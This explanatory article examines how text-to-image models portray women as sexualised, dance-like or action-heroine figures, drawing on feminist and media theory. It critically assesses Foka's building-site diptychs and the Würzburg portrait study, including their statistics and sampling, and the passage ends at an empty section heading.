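# Sexualised and action-heroine portrayals of women in AI-generated images

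## Background: sexualisation, the action heroine and how image models work

Text-to-image models are AI systems that produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Models that could make realistic pictures became available to the public in 2022, and researchers soon began comparing the women and men in those pictures. A recurring complaint is that the women seem to be posing while the men seem to be working.

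In *She Works, He Works* (2025), the artist and AI researcher Amalia Foka gave the image models DALL-E and Midjourney pairs of building-site prompts that differed only in their pronouns. For a carpenter on a high beam, "he" produced a man in a hard hat with a secure stance, while "she" produced a bareheaded woman in a tank top and ripped jeans, balancing like a ballet dancer. For a site manager in the mud, "he" produced an upright man in practical clothes, while "she" produced a hunched figure whose pose reminded Foka of Lara Croft, the heroine of the *Tomb Raider* video games.

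The site manager is an example of action-heroine framing, which puts a woman in the close-fitting clothes and crouching, striding or combat-ready poses of action films and games. The carpenter is an example of dance-like framing, which turns a woman's work into graceful movement and draws attention to her body rather than the task. Psychologists, philosophers and film critics were arguing about such pictures decades before image models existed, and much of the vocabulary in today's studies comes from those arguments.

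### Sexualisation and objectification

A standard definition of sexualisation appears in the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007). The task force set sexualisation apart from healthy sexuality, which involves mutual respect between consenting partners, and gave four conditions:

- a person's value comes only from their sexual appeal or behaviour;
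- others hold the person to a standard that equates a narrow kind of attractiveness with being sexy;
- others make the person into a thing for sexual use, and do not see someone who can act and decide;
- someone imposes sexuality on the person inappropriately.

Any one of the four conditions is enough to count as sexualisation. The task force wrote about girls but stated that anyone can be sexualised, including men. In one of its examples, which is similar to the building site, a coach or local journalist plays up the sex appeal of a girls' soccer team to attract fans, although the girls are there to play.

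In pictures of people at work, sexualisation means presenting a person mainly through sexual appeal when the subject or task gives no reason for it. By this definition, a bricklayer shown in a swimsuit is very probably sexualised, but a swimmer is not. Neither good looks nor drama is enough on its own. For example, a woman crouching on a girder in a hard hat and reflective vest may look theatrical without looking sexual. Action-heroine framing and sexualisation therefore overlap but are not the same.

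Objectification is a wider idea. In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defines it as treating a human being as a thing, and lists seven ways of doing so. They are using a person as a tool, denying their autonomy, and treating them as inert, as interchangeable with others, as something it is permissible to break into, as something one can own or sell, or as someone whose feelings do not count. Nussbaum does not settle how many of these it takes, and calls objectification "a relatively loose cluster-term". It need not be sexual. One of her examples is a pair of characters in Henry James who regard their spouses as fine antiques.

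Of Nussbaum's examples, the one from *Playboy* is the most relevant to pictures of women doing something well. In April 1995 the magazine printed three photographs of an actress playing in a celebrity tennis tournament, her skirt hiked up to show her underwear, over the caption "Why We Love Tennis". In Nussbaum's reading, the woman believes she is displaying athletic skill, and the magazine turns the display into a sexual one. She argues that some forms of objectification are compatible with equality and consent, and that one has to look at the context to tell which.

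A bricklayer in a generated image isn't a real person whose skill or feelings can be disregarded, so an objection to her picture has to concern its effect on the people who see it or what it conveys about women generally. A picture objectifies a person when it shows them as a body or thing to be looked at or used, rather than as someone who thinks and acts. *Objectification Theory* (Fredrickson and Roberts, 1997) proposes one way objectification could affect real women: girls and women in a culture that sexually objectifies the female body learn to see themselves as an observer would, which can lead them to monitor their own bodies habitually. The theory is about people who live in such a culture and does not provide a test for deciding which pictures are objectifying.

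### The male gaze and the poses of advertising

Laura Mulvey's *Visual Pleasure and Narrative Cinema* (1975), an essay on Hollywood film, gave critics the phrase "male gaze". Mulvey argues that men in mainstream film look at women and move the story along. Costume, lighting and framing prepare the women for display, giving them what she calls "to-be-looked-at-ness". One of her examples is Marilyn Monroe's first appearance in *River of No Return*, where the plot pauses while Monroe performs for the men in the film and the audience shares their view of her.

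Mulvey explained the male gaze through Freud, as driven by men's castration anxiety, but many people who use the term today leave that part out. In *Freud, Hollywood and the male gaze* (2024), Mulvey calls the term "overused, over-generalised". Her observation about form doesn't depend on the psychoanalysis. She locates the gaze in the framing, lighting and camera angle, so it reaches women in the audience as well as men. By the same reasoning, an AI-generated image can have this quality regardless of who typed the prompt.

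The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Gender Advertisements* (1976) sorted hundreds of press pictures, most of them advertisements, into recurring poses. Goffman noted that women often trace the outline of an object, cradle it or barely brush it with their fingers, and he contrasted this "feminine touch" with the practical kind that grasps and holds. A trowel resting on a woman's fingertips, for example, looks like a prop rather than a tool in use. He read the bent knee as the stance of someone who does not expect to have to fight or flee, and the tilted head as a sign of submission and a wish to please. He also remarked that men in advertisements seem serious about what they wear, while women seem to be trying on a costume.

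Goffman chose the pictures to fit his themes, and he warned that they do not represent advertising in general, let alone real behaviour. His book is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but it is not evidence of how common those things are. He also suggested that readers test a picture by imagining it with the sexes switched and seeing whether it looks odd. With an image model, anyone can carry out this test by changing a pronoun in the prompt and running it again.

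He also offered an explanation of why posed pictures rely on stereotypes. A still cannot show an action unfolding, so the photographer picks a moment that stands for the whole sequence and can be understood at a glance. Generated pictures have the same constraint. A viewer immediately recognises a crouch on a girder as action, but may not recognise tightening a bolt as quickly. This could explain much of the theatricality in pictures of work, but not why the women would be more theatrical than the men.

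### The action heroine

The action heroine in Foka's comparison has a long screen history. Van Raalte and Pheasant-Kelly, in *Reimagining the Action Heroine for the Twenty-First Century*, trace her from the 1914 serial *The Perils of Pauline* through Pam Grier's films of the 1970s and Hong Kong martial arts cinema to Ellen Ripley and Sarah Connor. Such women were always scarce. They challenge a convention that treats action as masculine and passivity as feminine, and feminist critics have described how films soften that challenge by making the heroine extra feminine, eroticising her, or presenting her power as accidental or temporary. She also tends to be the only woman in the story, which makes her look like an exception, although recent films and series more often give her female allies.

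Lara Croft is a clear example of the ambiguity. She first appeared in 1996 as the playable lead of *Tomb Raider*, when most game heroes were men. Helen Kennedy's *Lara Croft* (2002) describes her as "simultaneously the hero (active) and the heroine (to be looked at)". Kennedy notes that she carries guns through caves and tombs, with no romance to distract her, in a kind of story where women had mostly been love interests or victims. She also has an exaggerated bust and a tiny waist, which the marketing emphasised. Her creator, Toby Gard, said in a 1997 interview quoted in Mikula's *Gender and Videogames* (2003) that he had designed a tough, self-reliant, intelligent woman who happened to have "an unbelievable figure".

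Such a character does not fit easily into Mulvey's scheme. Her 1975 essay leaves films with a female lead to a footnote, which mentions a study of one such film where the heroine's strength proved "more apparent than real". Mukherjee (2025) notes in *Lara's Empire* that whether such heroines empower women is still disputed. Engelbrecht finds in *The New Lara Phenomenon* that the games of 2013 to 2018 departed from the older type of Lara Croft, so "like Lara Croft" is a slightly vague description of a pose.

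In the game, Lara Croft climbs, shoots and solves puzzles, and the player does these things through her. A single generated image of a site manager in Croft's stance keeps the pose and perhaps the clothes, but shows almost nothing of what made the character capable. Unless the image also shows the woman doing her job, it mostly just puts her on display.

### How a picture is made

Five steps lead from photographs on the web to a new picture of, say, a bricklayer. Women's looks could shift at any of them.

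Developers begin by collecting images with captions, often hundreds of millions of pairs or more. *Pixels of Prejudice*, a paper from journalism research, notes that the images often come from the web and that their stereotypes pass into the output. If captions containing "woman" mostly accompany fashion shots and film stills, while captions containing "man" accompany a wider mix of images, the collection is lopsided before training begins.

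Developers then filter the data, because much of what they collect is of poor quality. They commonly use CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions that scores how well a picture and a text match, and discard the pairs that match badly. An NSFW ("not safe for work") detector estimates how sexually explicit or suggestive a picture is, so that developers can remove pictures that score above a chosen limit. Some developers also use an aesthetic predictor, which scores pictures for visual appeal, and keep the high scorers. These filters may work against each other, since a strict NSFW limit removes nudity while an aesthetic predictor could score glamour portraits above snapshots of women in overalls.

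Training is the third step. In diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion and several versions of DALL-E, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After enough examples, it can start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit until a new picture appears. In the process, the model learns which looks go with which words, such as hard hats with carpenters, without anyone writing a rule. When a prompt does not specify a feature such as clothing or pose, the model uses a default, which is whatever was typical in training.

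Many developers then tune the model towards pictures that people like. They show people two or more pictures for the same prompt, record the choices, and train a preference model to predict them. They can use the preference model's scores to train the image model further, or to rank finished pictures and show users only the highest-scoring ones. A person choosing between two pictures of bricklayers may pick the one with the prettier bricklayer without giving the bricklaying much thought. Over many choices, even a mild preference for prettier people could lead the model to produce them more often.

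The last step is the user's prompt. Many systems make two noise predictions at each stage of the clean-up, one that takes the prompt into account ($\epsilon_{p}$) and one that ignores it ($\epsilon_{0}$), and combine them as

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{0} + w\,(\epsilon_{p} - \epsilon_{0}).$$

When $w$ is above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely than training alone would make it, but the model's associations are also exaggerated. If "she" already makes long, loose hair more likely, a higher $w$ makes it more likely still. The prompt may also be rewritten before it reaches the image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, observed during their experiment that OpenAI altered prompts behind the scenes. A rewriter of this kind might add "female" to balance the numbers of men and women, or "wind-blown hair" to make the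 scene livelier, and the user may never see the added words.

### Kinds of bias, and who asked for what

Representational bias means that a group appears more or less often than it would under a chosen standard, while presentational bias means that the group is shown in a systematically different manner. If a model produces a hundred pictures of construction workers and only four show women, the first concerns whether four is too few, and the second concerns whether those women differ from the ninety-six men in pose, clothing and expression. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) make a similar distinction, and Sun and colleagues (2023) had earlier used both terms in *Smiling Women Pitching Down*, an audit of DALL-E 2. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "stereotyping bias" for something close to presentational bias, in which a model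 links a group to clothing, posture or a role that the prompt did not mention.

The result of any count depends on the standard chosen. Four women in a hundred pictures might match the workforce of some country and still fall far short of half. Sun and colleagues compared their pictures with both census figures and Google Images, which may not agree. Presentational bias is usually measured by comparing women with men in the same job. Correcting one bias can leave the other unchanged. If a developer adds the word "female" to half of all prompts, the next hundred pictures may show fifty women, but all fifty could be in tank tops. Sexualisation is a presentational bias, so it can't be detected by counting how many women appear.

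Sexualisation is requested when the user's prompt calls for it, as in "pin-up girl on a scaffold". It is default when the system adds it unprompted, for example by giving the woman a bare midriff in response to "site manager, she is checking the plans". Pictures collected from a public gallery include both kinds, so a high share of sexualised women among them might reflect what people wanted, what the model added, or both. Requested pictures also raise separate questions, above all when they show a real person who never agreed to it.

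Many prompts fall between requesting a sexualised portrayal and leaving it entirely to the system's defaults. A user who types "warrior queen, cinematic" is asking for armour and drama, but not for armour that leaves the stomach bare. Foka's prompts contained dance metaphors for both men and women, so some gracefulness was requested, and only the difference between the portrayals of men and women can count as a default. Automatic prompt rewriting makes the distinction harder to draw. If the system adds "alluring" to a plain prompt, the image model has followed its instructions, but the user did not ask for that quality and so experiences it as a default.

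## Women and men on the building site: the study that described the pattern

The description of AI-generated women at work as action heroines and dancers comes from an art project. Foka posted *She Works, He Works* as a preprint in July 2024, and a revised version with a new subtitle appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Symposium on Electronic Art in Seoul. ISEA2025's *Full Program* (2025) lists an artist talk about the project on 26 May. The project also appeared in a computer vision conference's AI art gallery, where CVF's *2025 identity* (2025) presents the pairs of pictures as diptychs.

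Foka had earlier asked image models to reinterpret two artworks, the ancient Greek statue *Winged Victory of Samothrace* and Judy Chicago's feminist installation *The Dinner Party*. The models tended to produce male figures for prompts about power or victory, even when the prompts used feminine pronouns. The building site was a way to study the same problem in a male-dominated industry with strong visual conventions.

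The project takes its theory from the art historian Griselda Pollock, who argued in 1988 that pictures of women work as signs and help to keep gender roles in place. Following Pollock, Foka compared the figures' body language, clothing, facial expressions, tools and surroundings. The pictures came from the versions of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney available in about the spring of 2024, and later versions may produce different results.

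### Eight scenes in two versions

Each of the eight prompts is a small titled scene with a "she" version and a "he" version. Five are about a site manager, and the other three are about a carpenter, a mason and an ironworker.

The scenes are ornate. "Dawn's Symphony of Industry" shows a manager surveying the site at sunrise and mixes "steel and concrete" with "symphony" and "ballet", which Foka regards as feminine-coded language. "A Tapestry of Skill and Grit" uses words from weaving to describe a manager guiding the workers. "A Conductor of Controlled Chaos" compares the manager to an orchestra conductor, and "A Symphony of Sweat and Sacrifice" contrasts "muddy chaos" with the "quiet triumph" of the rising building. "Muddied Grit" is about determination in bad conditions. The carpenter performs a "ballet" on a beam high above a city, the mason labours under the sun, and the ironworker is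 "dancing" on steel beams.

Foka calls this deliberately "misusing" the models. Soft or artistic words in a rough setting carry conflicting associations, and the artist wanted to see whether a model would combine them in the same way for a woman as for a man. Foka also makes the stronger claim that the method isolates gender, and that any difference within a pair is therefore directly attributable to it.

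### The eight pairs

Both models ran every prompt, and Foka published one pair of pictures for each. The table groups the pairs by how they present the woman.

| Pair and model | The woman | The man | Foka's reading | Framing of the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddied Grit (DALL-E) | Hunched pose like Lara Croft's; her figure and muddy boots stand out | Just as muddy, but upright, in practical clothes and watching the site | Her body and looks matter more than her job | Action heroine |
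| A Tapestry of Skill and Grit (DALL-E) | Deep crouch and intense stare; hard hat and reflective vest | Upright and composed in a suit | She lacks his calm authority | Action heroine |
| Carpenter: A Ballet of Balance (model not stated) | Balances like a dancer; bareheaded with flowing hair, in a tank top and ripped jeans | Secure stance, attention on the work; hard hat | The picture emphasises her form over her expertise | Dance-like |
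| Mason: The Art of Endurance (DALL-E) | Stylised, dance-like pose | Posture of physical effort; muscular and lightly dressed | She is there to look good, he is there to work | Dance-like |
| Ironworker Defying Gravity (Midjourney) | Careful pose on the steel; essential safety gear missing | Confident, attention on his tools; full safety gear | Expertise in dangerous work belongs to men | Graceful, although Foka calls the pose "cautious" |
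| Dawn's Symphony of Industry (Midjourney) | Relaxed posture; casual clothes | Engaged stance; professional workwear | Men have more authority | Passive |
| A Conductor of Controlled Chaos (Midjourney) | Seems disconnected from the scene | Active, with a focused expression | Women are passive and men take charge | Passive |
| A Symphony of Sweat and Sacrifice (DALL-E) | Stands in chaos that looks almost post-apocalyptic | Stands on an orderly site | Her leadership means struggle, his means success | Vulnerable |

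The action heroine appears in two of the eight pairs, both from DALL-E. The two Midjourney site managers are the passive ones. DALL-E may have tended to produce more dramatic images than Midjourney, but because only one pair was published per prompt, we cannot check whether Midjourney also turned the "Tapestry" manager into an action heroine.

In the abstract, Foka writes that the models "tend to sexualize female figures", but the analysis finds sexualisation in only three of the eight pairs: "Muddied Grit", the carpenter and the mason. The carpenter is the most convincing example, because a woman working on a high beam needs a helmet and has no reason to be in a tank top with her hair loose. In "Muddied Grit" the case depends more on the pose and on where the viewer looks. The other five pairs are about authority, hardship and safety equipment. They may well be unfair to women, for example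 by making a manager look detached from her building site, but that isn't sexualisation.

### Details that cut the other way

In the "Tapestry" pair, the woman is dressed for a building site, in a vest and hard hat, while the man wears a suit. This fits poorly with Foka's general conclusion that the men are consistently well prepared and the women are not.

Foka's *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) discusses this pair at greater length and describes the woman more favourably. Foka writes that her crouch conveys agility, strength and determination, but looks theatrical and untypical of a real site manager. Foka then suggests that the contrast may perpetuate a stereotype of women as less competent or less authoritative than men. The claim about authority is plausible, since site managers don't usually crouch while running a site, but the claim about competence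 is harder to see in the picture because the woman looks, if anything, more capable than the job requires.

The mason pair has a similar complication. The man is muscular and lightly dressed, and if the woman had been shown that way, a critic might well have objected that the picture dwelt on her body. Foka reads the man's posture as the effort that the job requires, which is reasonable given a prompt about strength and endurance, and he does at least seem to be doing something. Still, the contrast is not simply between a woman on display and a man whose body goes unnoticed.

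The interpretations of the images are also open to some dispute. In "Dawn's Symphony of Industry", the woman's relaxed posture counts against her authority, while in the "Tapestry" pair, according to the Foka framework paper, the man's relaxed posture contributes to his. The two cases differ in other ways, above all in clothing, and a relaxed man in a suit probably does look more like the boss than a relaxed woman in casual clothes. But if a woman who moves energetically is seen as theatrical and a woman who stands still is seen as passive, it is hard to say which portrayal would count as fair. Similarly, the ironworker's caution could be a sign that she knows the job, since she is on a narrow beam far above the ground.

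An analyst can limit this problem by listing beforehand which poses and clothes would count as authoritative, and by having several people apply the list to the pictures separately. These raters would still see whether they were judging a woman, but for pose, at least, the analyst can prevent this by reducing each person to a stick figure before anyone rates it. Foka reports no independent coding, with or without stick figures.

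### The ballet in the prompt

A more basic objection is that both versions of the carpenter prompt contain the word "ballet", so the image of the woman on the beam is not evidence of how often image generators make women look like dancers when the prompt does not mention dancing.

The word "ballet" stayed a metaphor for skilled balance in the man's picture but became a pose in the woman's. If the difference isn't luck, the pronoun changed how the model interpreted the rest of the sentence. This may be because most of the ballet pictures the model learned from showed women, so "ballet" was more likely to be read literally with "she" than with "he".

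Suppose that $D$ stands for the share of pictures with a dance-like pose. Foka's carpenter pair bears on the difference

$$D(\text{she, ballet}) - D(\text{he, ballet}),$$

whereas a claim about defaults needs

$$D(\text{she, plain}) - D(\text{he, plain}).$$

The gap between women and men can be very different depending on whether the prompt mentions ballet. For example, a model might show women dancing in eight pictures out of ten when the prompt mentions ballet and in one out of ten when it doesn't, while men dance in one out of ten with ballet and none without it. The gap would be 70 percentage points with ballet and 10 without it, so the ballet prompts would overstate the gap that plain prompts produce. They could also hide it. If mentioning ballet made men dance as often as women, the pair would show no gap, even if plain prompts produced one.

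The objection is strongest for the carpenter and the ironworker, whose prompts explicitly mention ballet and dancing, and weaker for the others. Foka describes the mason's prompt as stressing traditionally masculine qualities, so the woman's dance-like pose is harder to blame on the wording, although even a passing mention of rhythm could encourage it. The two action heroines have no obvious connection to dance. Their prompts are dramatic, with mud, grit and unwavering focus, and could reasonably lead a model to produce something cinematic. Here again the evidence comes from comparing the women with the men, who had the same grit in their prompts but came out looking like supervisors.

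The prompt "A Symphony of Sweat and Sacrifice" asks for both chaos and triumph. The woman's picture shows mostly chaos, and the man's shows mostly triumph. Foka takes this as a sign that the models associate women's leadership with struggle. That may be right, but a prompt with two moods will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other, so a single pair of images can't show whether the pronoun caused the difference.

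In *She Works, He Works*, Foka says the prompt includes "tapestry" and "weaves" because people associate them with feminine crafts, but in the framework paper, Foka says the same prompt deliberately avoids language explicitly associated with either sex. Foka also mentions in the framework paper that OpenAI rewrites DALL-E 3 prompts, so the "she" and "he" versions may not have been identical when they reached the image model.

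### Chance and selection

Image generation starts from random noise, so two runs of the same prompt give different pictures. A "she" prompt might produce a crouching figure and a "he" prompt an upright one, and the next two runs might do the reverse. When two prompts differ by only one word, that word may therefore not be the cause of a difference between their pictures.

A partial remedy was already in use before Foka's project. In *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, Mannering (2023) gave Stable Diffusion and the small model DALL-E mini paired prompts such as "A man holding an item" and "A woman holding an item". Both prompts in a pair used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, so only the gendered word changed. With fifty sentence templates, four gendered words and five pictures per prompt, each model produced 1,000 pictures. In the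 Stable Diffusion pictures, an automatic object detector found 38 ties and 7 handbags with the male prompts, and 5 ties and 25 handbags with the female ones. Across all the objects, a difference this large between the male and female prompts would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.000009).

Other early studies of these models found similar patterns in clothing. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that bow ties leaned towards masculine prompts, while veils and bikinis appeared almost entirely with feminine ones. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang, Turk and colleagues (2023) found that some models had trouble putting a tie on a woman even when the prompt asked for one. A gendered word can therefore change much more than the person shown, even when ballet isn't involved. This makes Foka's observations about clothing more believable. It offers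 little support for the observations about pose, because detecting a tie doesn't measure how someone is standing, and most of the gendered clothes in these studies aren't sexual.

What can one conclude from the fact that all eight of Foka's pairs point the same way? Suppose that the pronoun made no difference, and that each pair was as likely to favour the woman as the man. The chance that all eight would favour the man is

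$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{256},$$

or about 0.4%. From just sixteen pictures, that would be respectable evidence of bias.

However, the calculation only works if the pairs are a fair sample, and they are not. Foka generated multiple images for each prompt with each model, then chose the final ones for their ability to highlight "visual discrepancies and similarities" between the women and men, and for the stories they might suggest. The paper does not give the number of images per prompt or a selection rule that others could repeat. The criterion includes similarities, but all eight readings are based on a difference.

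Selection of this kind changes the odds dramatically. If Foka had $k$ independent pairs to choose from for each prompt, and the pronoun still made no difference, the chance of finding at least one stereotyped pair for every prompt would be

$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k\right)^8.$$

This is about 10% with two pairs to choose from, about 60% with four, and about 97% with eight. The value of $k$ is unknown, but two models making several images each could easily produce eight pairs.

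A model that always favoured men would also produce eight stereotyped pairs, without any searching. If the pairs were unselected, this result would be 256 times as likely under such a model as under an unbiased one. With eight candidates per prompt to choose from, it would be only 1.03 times as likely. The eight pairs are therefore compatible with a very strong bias or with hardly any. Finding out how common the pattern is requires a systematic sample like the one that Weinmann and colleagues collected from three image platforms.

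### What an artwork can establish

*She Works, He Works* is a work of art rather than a survey. Foka set out to examine the stories in the pictures, and selecting the most telling ones is a normal way to make art. Some of what the project offers would also be hard to get from a count.

Someone has to identify the action heroine as a category before anyone can count examples of it. Mannering's object detector could find handbags because its developers had trained it to recognise them, but it would have recorded a woman crouching like Lara Croft only as a person. Once a critic has described the pose, other researchers can define it, look for it in a large sample and find out how common it is.

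A close reading can also consider how details work together. In the "Tapestry" pair, a count of safety equipment would favour the woman, who has two items to the man's none. Yet many viewers would probably pick the man as the one in charge because of the combined effect of his suit, upright stance and calm expression. The framework paper makes a related point about technical metrics, which rate a picture's quality or its match with the prompt. A picture of a site manager in a superhero crouch could score well on both.

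One example is enough to support some claims. The carpenter picture shows that a widely used image model could respond to a description of skilled, dangerous work with a bareheaded woman in a tank top. The diptych format lets viewers compare the two images themselves, much as Goffman recommended imagining the sexes switched, and disagree with the artist about what they see.

Foka describes the artwork in terms that imply measurement, writing of a "consistent pattern" across all the scenarios and of images that "amplify" stereotypes. "Amplify" means that the models exaggerate a bias that already exists somewhere, for instance in their training pictures or in photographs of real building sites. Showing this would require measuring the bias in both the generated images and the source they are compared with, and the project measures neither.

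### Critical prompt engineering

Foka has since turned the method into a more general proposal called critical prompt engineering. Foka defines this as writing prompts that challenge the assumptions about power and inequality built into a model and studying how it responds, whereas users in ordinary prompt engineering adjust the wording until the model produces what they want. The simplest technique is changing a pronoun. Users can also change a word that indicates race or add language that carries a cultural stereotype. They need some theory to do this well. For example, someone who has read about the male gaze is more likely to notice a camera angle.

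In the framework paper, this is one of three approaches that Foka wants to combine with technical metrics. The others are art-historical analysis, which goes from the form of a picture to its symbols and social setting, and artistic exploration. Foka's example of artistic exploration also illustrates the problem of loaded wording. An earlier research team had used the prompt "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". Foka replaced it with a longer description of a person marked by "a lifetime of domestic labor" and holding a bright flower, in the spirit of the painter Kehinde Wiley's heroic portraits. DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all produced elderly people of colour, and Stable Diffusion produced only women. The prompt mentioned neither race nor gender, so those results are evidence about the models. But Foka acknowledges that the phrase about a lifetime of labour probably influenced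 the age of the people shown. The same caution applies to images of a carpenter when the prompt mentions a ballet.

Foka acknowledges that the interpretation is subjective and depends on the analyst's grasp of critical theory, and that prompts can bring in the assumptions of whoever writes them. The paper recommends standard procedures, including fixed seeds, a record of the models and settings, and random or stratified sampling to choose which pictures to analyse. The figure of 1 in 256 in *She Works, He Works* would be much more informative if that study had used random sampling.

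A later project used this method in teaching. *Playing Bias* (Foka, 2026) describes three classroom games for a fine-arts course with 15 students at the University of Ioannina in Greece. In one game, teams are asked to write three pairs of prompts each. Within a pair, a single cue changes while an unexpected symbol, the "motif", stays the same. The theme was the carpenter, the cue was gender and the motif was again ballet. According to Foka, the images consistently showed the men as competent and well equipped, while the women posed decoratively with flowing hair or dramatic lighting, rather like models in an advertisement.

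The exercise gives some support to the original finding, since the pictures were new and Foka was no longer the only person looking at them, but it isn't an independent replication. The guiding example was Foka's diptych of construction and ballet, and the students chose what to compare, such as "safety versus spectacle", before they generated anything. They also had a glossary that linked terms like "male gaze" to visual cues. Students prepared this way will be good at spotting decorative women, but perhaps less good at spotting decorative men.

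In the games, teams score points separately for an observation, an interpretation and a testable hypothesis, a distinction the original project could have used. For the "Tapestry" pair, the observation would be that the woman crouches and the man stands, and the interpretation would be that she resembles an action heroine. The hypothesis might be that DALL-E makes female managers crouch more often than male ones, which anybody could check by generating a few hundred images of managers. *She Works, He Works* tends not to separate these steps, so a reader who accepts that the woman crouches may end up accepting the hypothesis too.

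Foka calls the classroom findings "illustrative rather than confirmatory". One person coded the material, and the results may depend on the seed, the model version and the motif. The choice of motif is a further complication, because teams must reject any motif that becomes mere ornament in a trial run. Foka plans to add a second coder, repeat the prompts with many seeds and across model versions, and compare several preregistered motifs. The most useful addition would be a set of prompts without a motif, because someone who needs a picture of a carpenter for a safety leaflet is unlikely to include a motif such as ballet in the prompt.

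## Pose, face and body in larger samples

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) of the University of Würzburg asked image models for a "color portrait photograph" of a woman or a man and measured the results. The prompts included no motif.

The researchers made 1,344 pictures with DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They collected half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, so that a temporary change at one company would be less likely to determine the result. They also preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and methods on record in advance. The prompts "man" and "woman" produced 768 of the pictures, 384 each. The other 576 came from the prompts "person", "competent person" and "warm person", which did not specify a gender.

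This design avoids the main weakness of Foka's pairs because nobody selected the most telling pictures. However, a portrait shows no job or tools, and often little of the body.

### Faces, smiles and tilted heads

The researchers measured three features that psychologists associate with status. The first, facial prominence, is the share of a picture that the face takes up. Pictures tend to show more of men's faces and more of women's bodies. This pattern, called face-ism, appears in painted portraits, television commercials and the profile photos people choose for themselves. A prominent face can make a person seem more competent, while a less prominent one is associated with more attention to the person's body and less to their mind.

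Weinmann and colleagues used OpenFace, a program that finds landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and divided the area of the face by the area of the picture. The traditional method divides the height of the face by the visible height of the person. On 30 random pictures, the two methods agreed well (r = 0.87).

The researchers had planned to record only whether each face smiled. This didn't work because all 258 of DALL-E's faces smiled, as did 249 of Stable Diffusion's 256, but only two of Midjourney's did. They instead measured how strongly the smiling faces from DALL-E and Stable Diffusion smiled. They drew a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and a point midway between the lips, and averaged the angles at the corners. These angles are zero in a straight mouth and grow as the corners rise. People judge unsmiling faces as more dominant, and they expect women to smile partly because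 they see women as less dominant.

Head tilt is the angle at which the head leans towards one shoulder. Goffman saw it as a sign of submission, and later researchers found that women tilt their heads more than men in paintings from the fourteenth century onwards.

All three differences went in the expected direction. The face filled 13% of the average man's portrait and 10% of the average woman's. The standardised difference, $d$, is 0.66, which means that the two averages are 0.66 standard deviations apart. If both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a random man's portrait has a larger face share than a random woman's is

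$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.66}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.68,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With no difference, the chance would be 50%. So the difference is substantial, but about a third of random pairs would show the woman with the larger face share.

Women's heads tilted by 7.7 degrees on average and men's by 5.6 ($d$ = 0.35), so in a random pair of a woman and a man, the woman's head would be more tilted about 60% of the time. The smile angle averaged 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. On a mouth five centimetres wide, the middle would be about 7.5 millimetres below the corners for a woman and 6 for a man.

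These averages hide large differences between the three platforms:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial prominence | Higher for men (largest gap) | Higher for men | No difference |
| Smile strength | Stronger for women | Almost nobody smiled | Stronger for women |
| Head tilt | Greater for women | No significant difference | Slightly greater for women |
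| Women shown for "person" | 48% | 84% | 88% |
| Women shown for "competent person" | 28% | 42% | 0% |

The head-tilt result comes mostly from DALL-E. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly five or six degrees in its pictures, which a viewer might well notice. According to Weinmann and colleagues, Stable Diffusion produced portraits only in the narrow sense, while the other two models also produced pictures that showed more of the body. This probably explains why Stable Diffusion had no gap in facial prominence, since pictures that hardly show bodies can't show more of women's bodies than men's.

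Foka's two action heroines also came from DALL-E 3, but the Würzburg study could not have detected them because the researchers measured only faces. They also replaced 59 Midjourney pictures in which the face was missing, covered or turned too far away, because the software needs a face. This may have removed some of the more dramatic pictures.

These measures do not show sexualisation either. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that low facial prominence may contribute to the objectification of women, which is plausible for portraits. In a picture of someone at work, though, the face has to be fairly small to leave room for the hands and the job. A full-length picture of a bricklayer would have low facial prominence but would show the work better than a close-up. The smile result also needs some care, because the difference in smiling between real women and men is larger when women know they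 are being watched, as they do when posing for a portrait.

### The "competent person"

The prompt "person" produced women in 141 of 192 pictures (73%), although Weinmann and colleagues had expected mostly men. Adding "warm" made almost no difference (71%), but adding "competent" reduced the share of women to 45 of 192 (23%).

The researchers express this change as an odds ratio. The odds of a man are the number of men divided by the number of women, which gives 147/45 for "competent person" and 51/141 for "person". The ratio between them is

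$$\frac{147/45}{51/141} \approx \frac{3.27}{0.362} \approx 9.03.$$

With the word "competent", the share of men rose from 27% to 77%, a factor of 2.9. The paper describes a man as "9.03 times more likely", but that figure applies only to the odds.

The effect was most extreme in Stable Diffusion, where changing a single word cut the number of women from 56 in 64 pictures to none. In Midjourney, it halved the number, from 54 to 27. Weinmann and colleagues still find no overrepresentation of men in Midjourney's competent people, because they compare the results with an even split, and 27 women out of 64 is not significantly different from half.

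The researchers offer two possible reasons why the prompt "person" produced many women. Companies may have adjusted their models to show more women, or the words "color portrait" may suggest a woman. The prompt "warm person" may also have produced people in woolly hats rather than people with a warm manner, so the researchers recommend trying "friendly" instead.

This finding is about representational bias, meaning who appears in the images. No prompt asked for a competent woman, so the finding doesn't show whether a model that associates competence with men would also draw a competent woman less seriously.

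### Women and men at work

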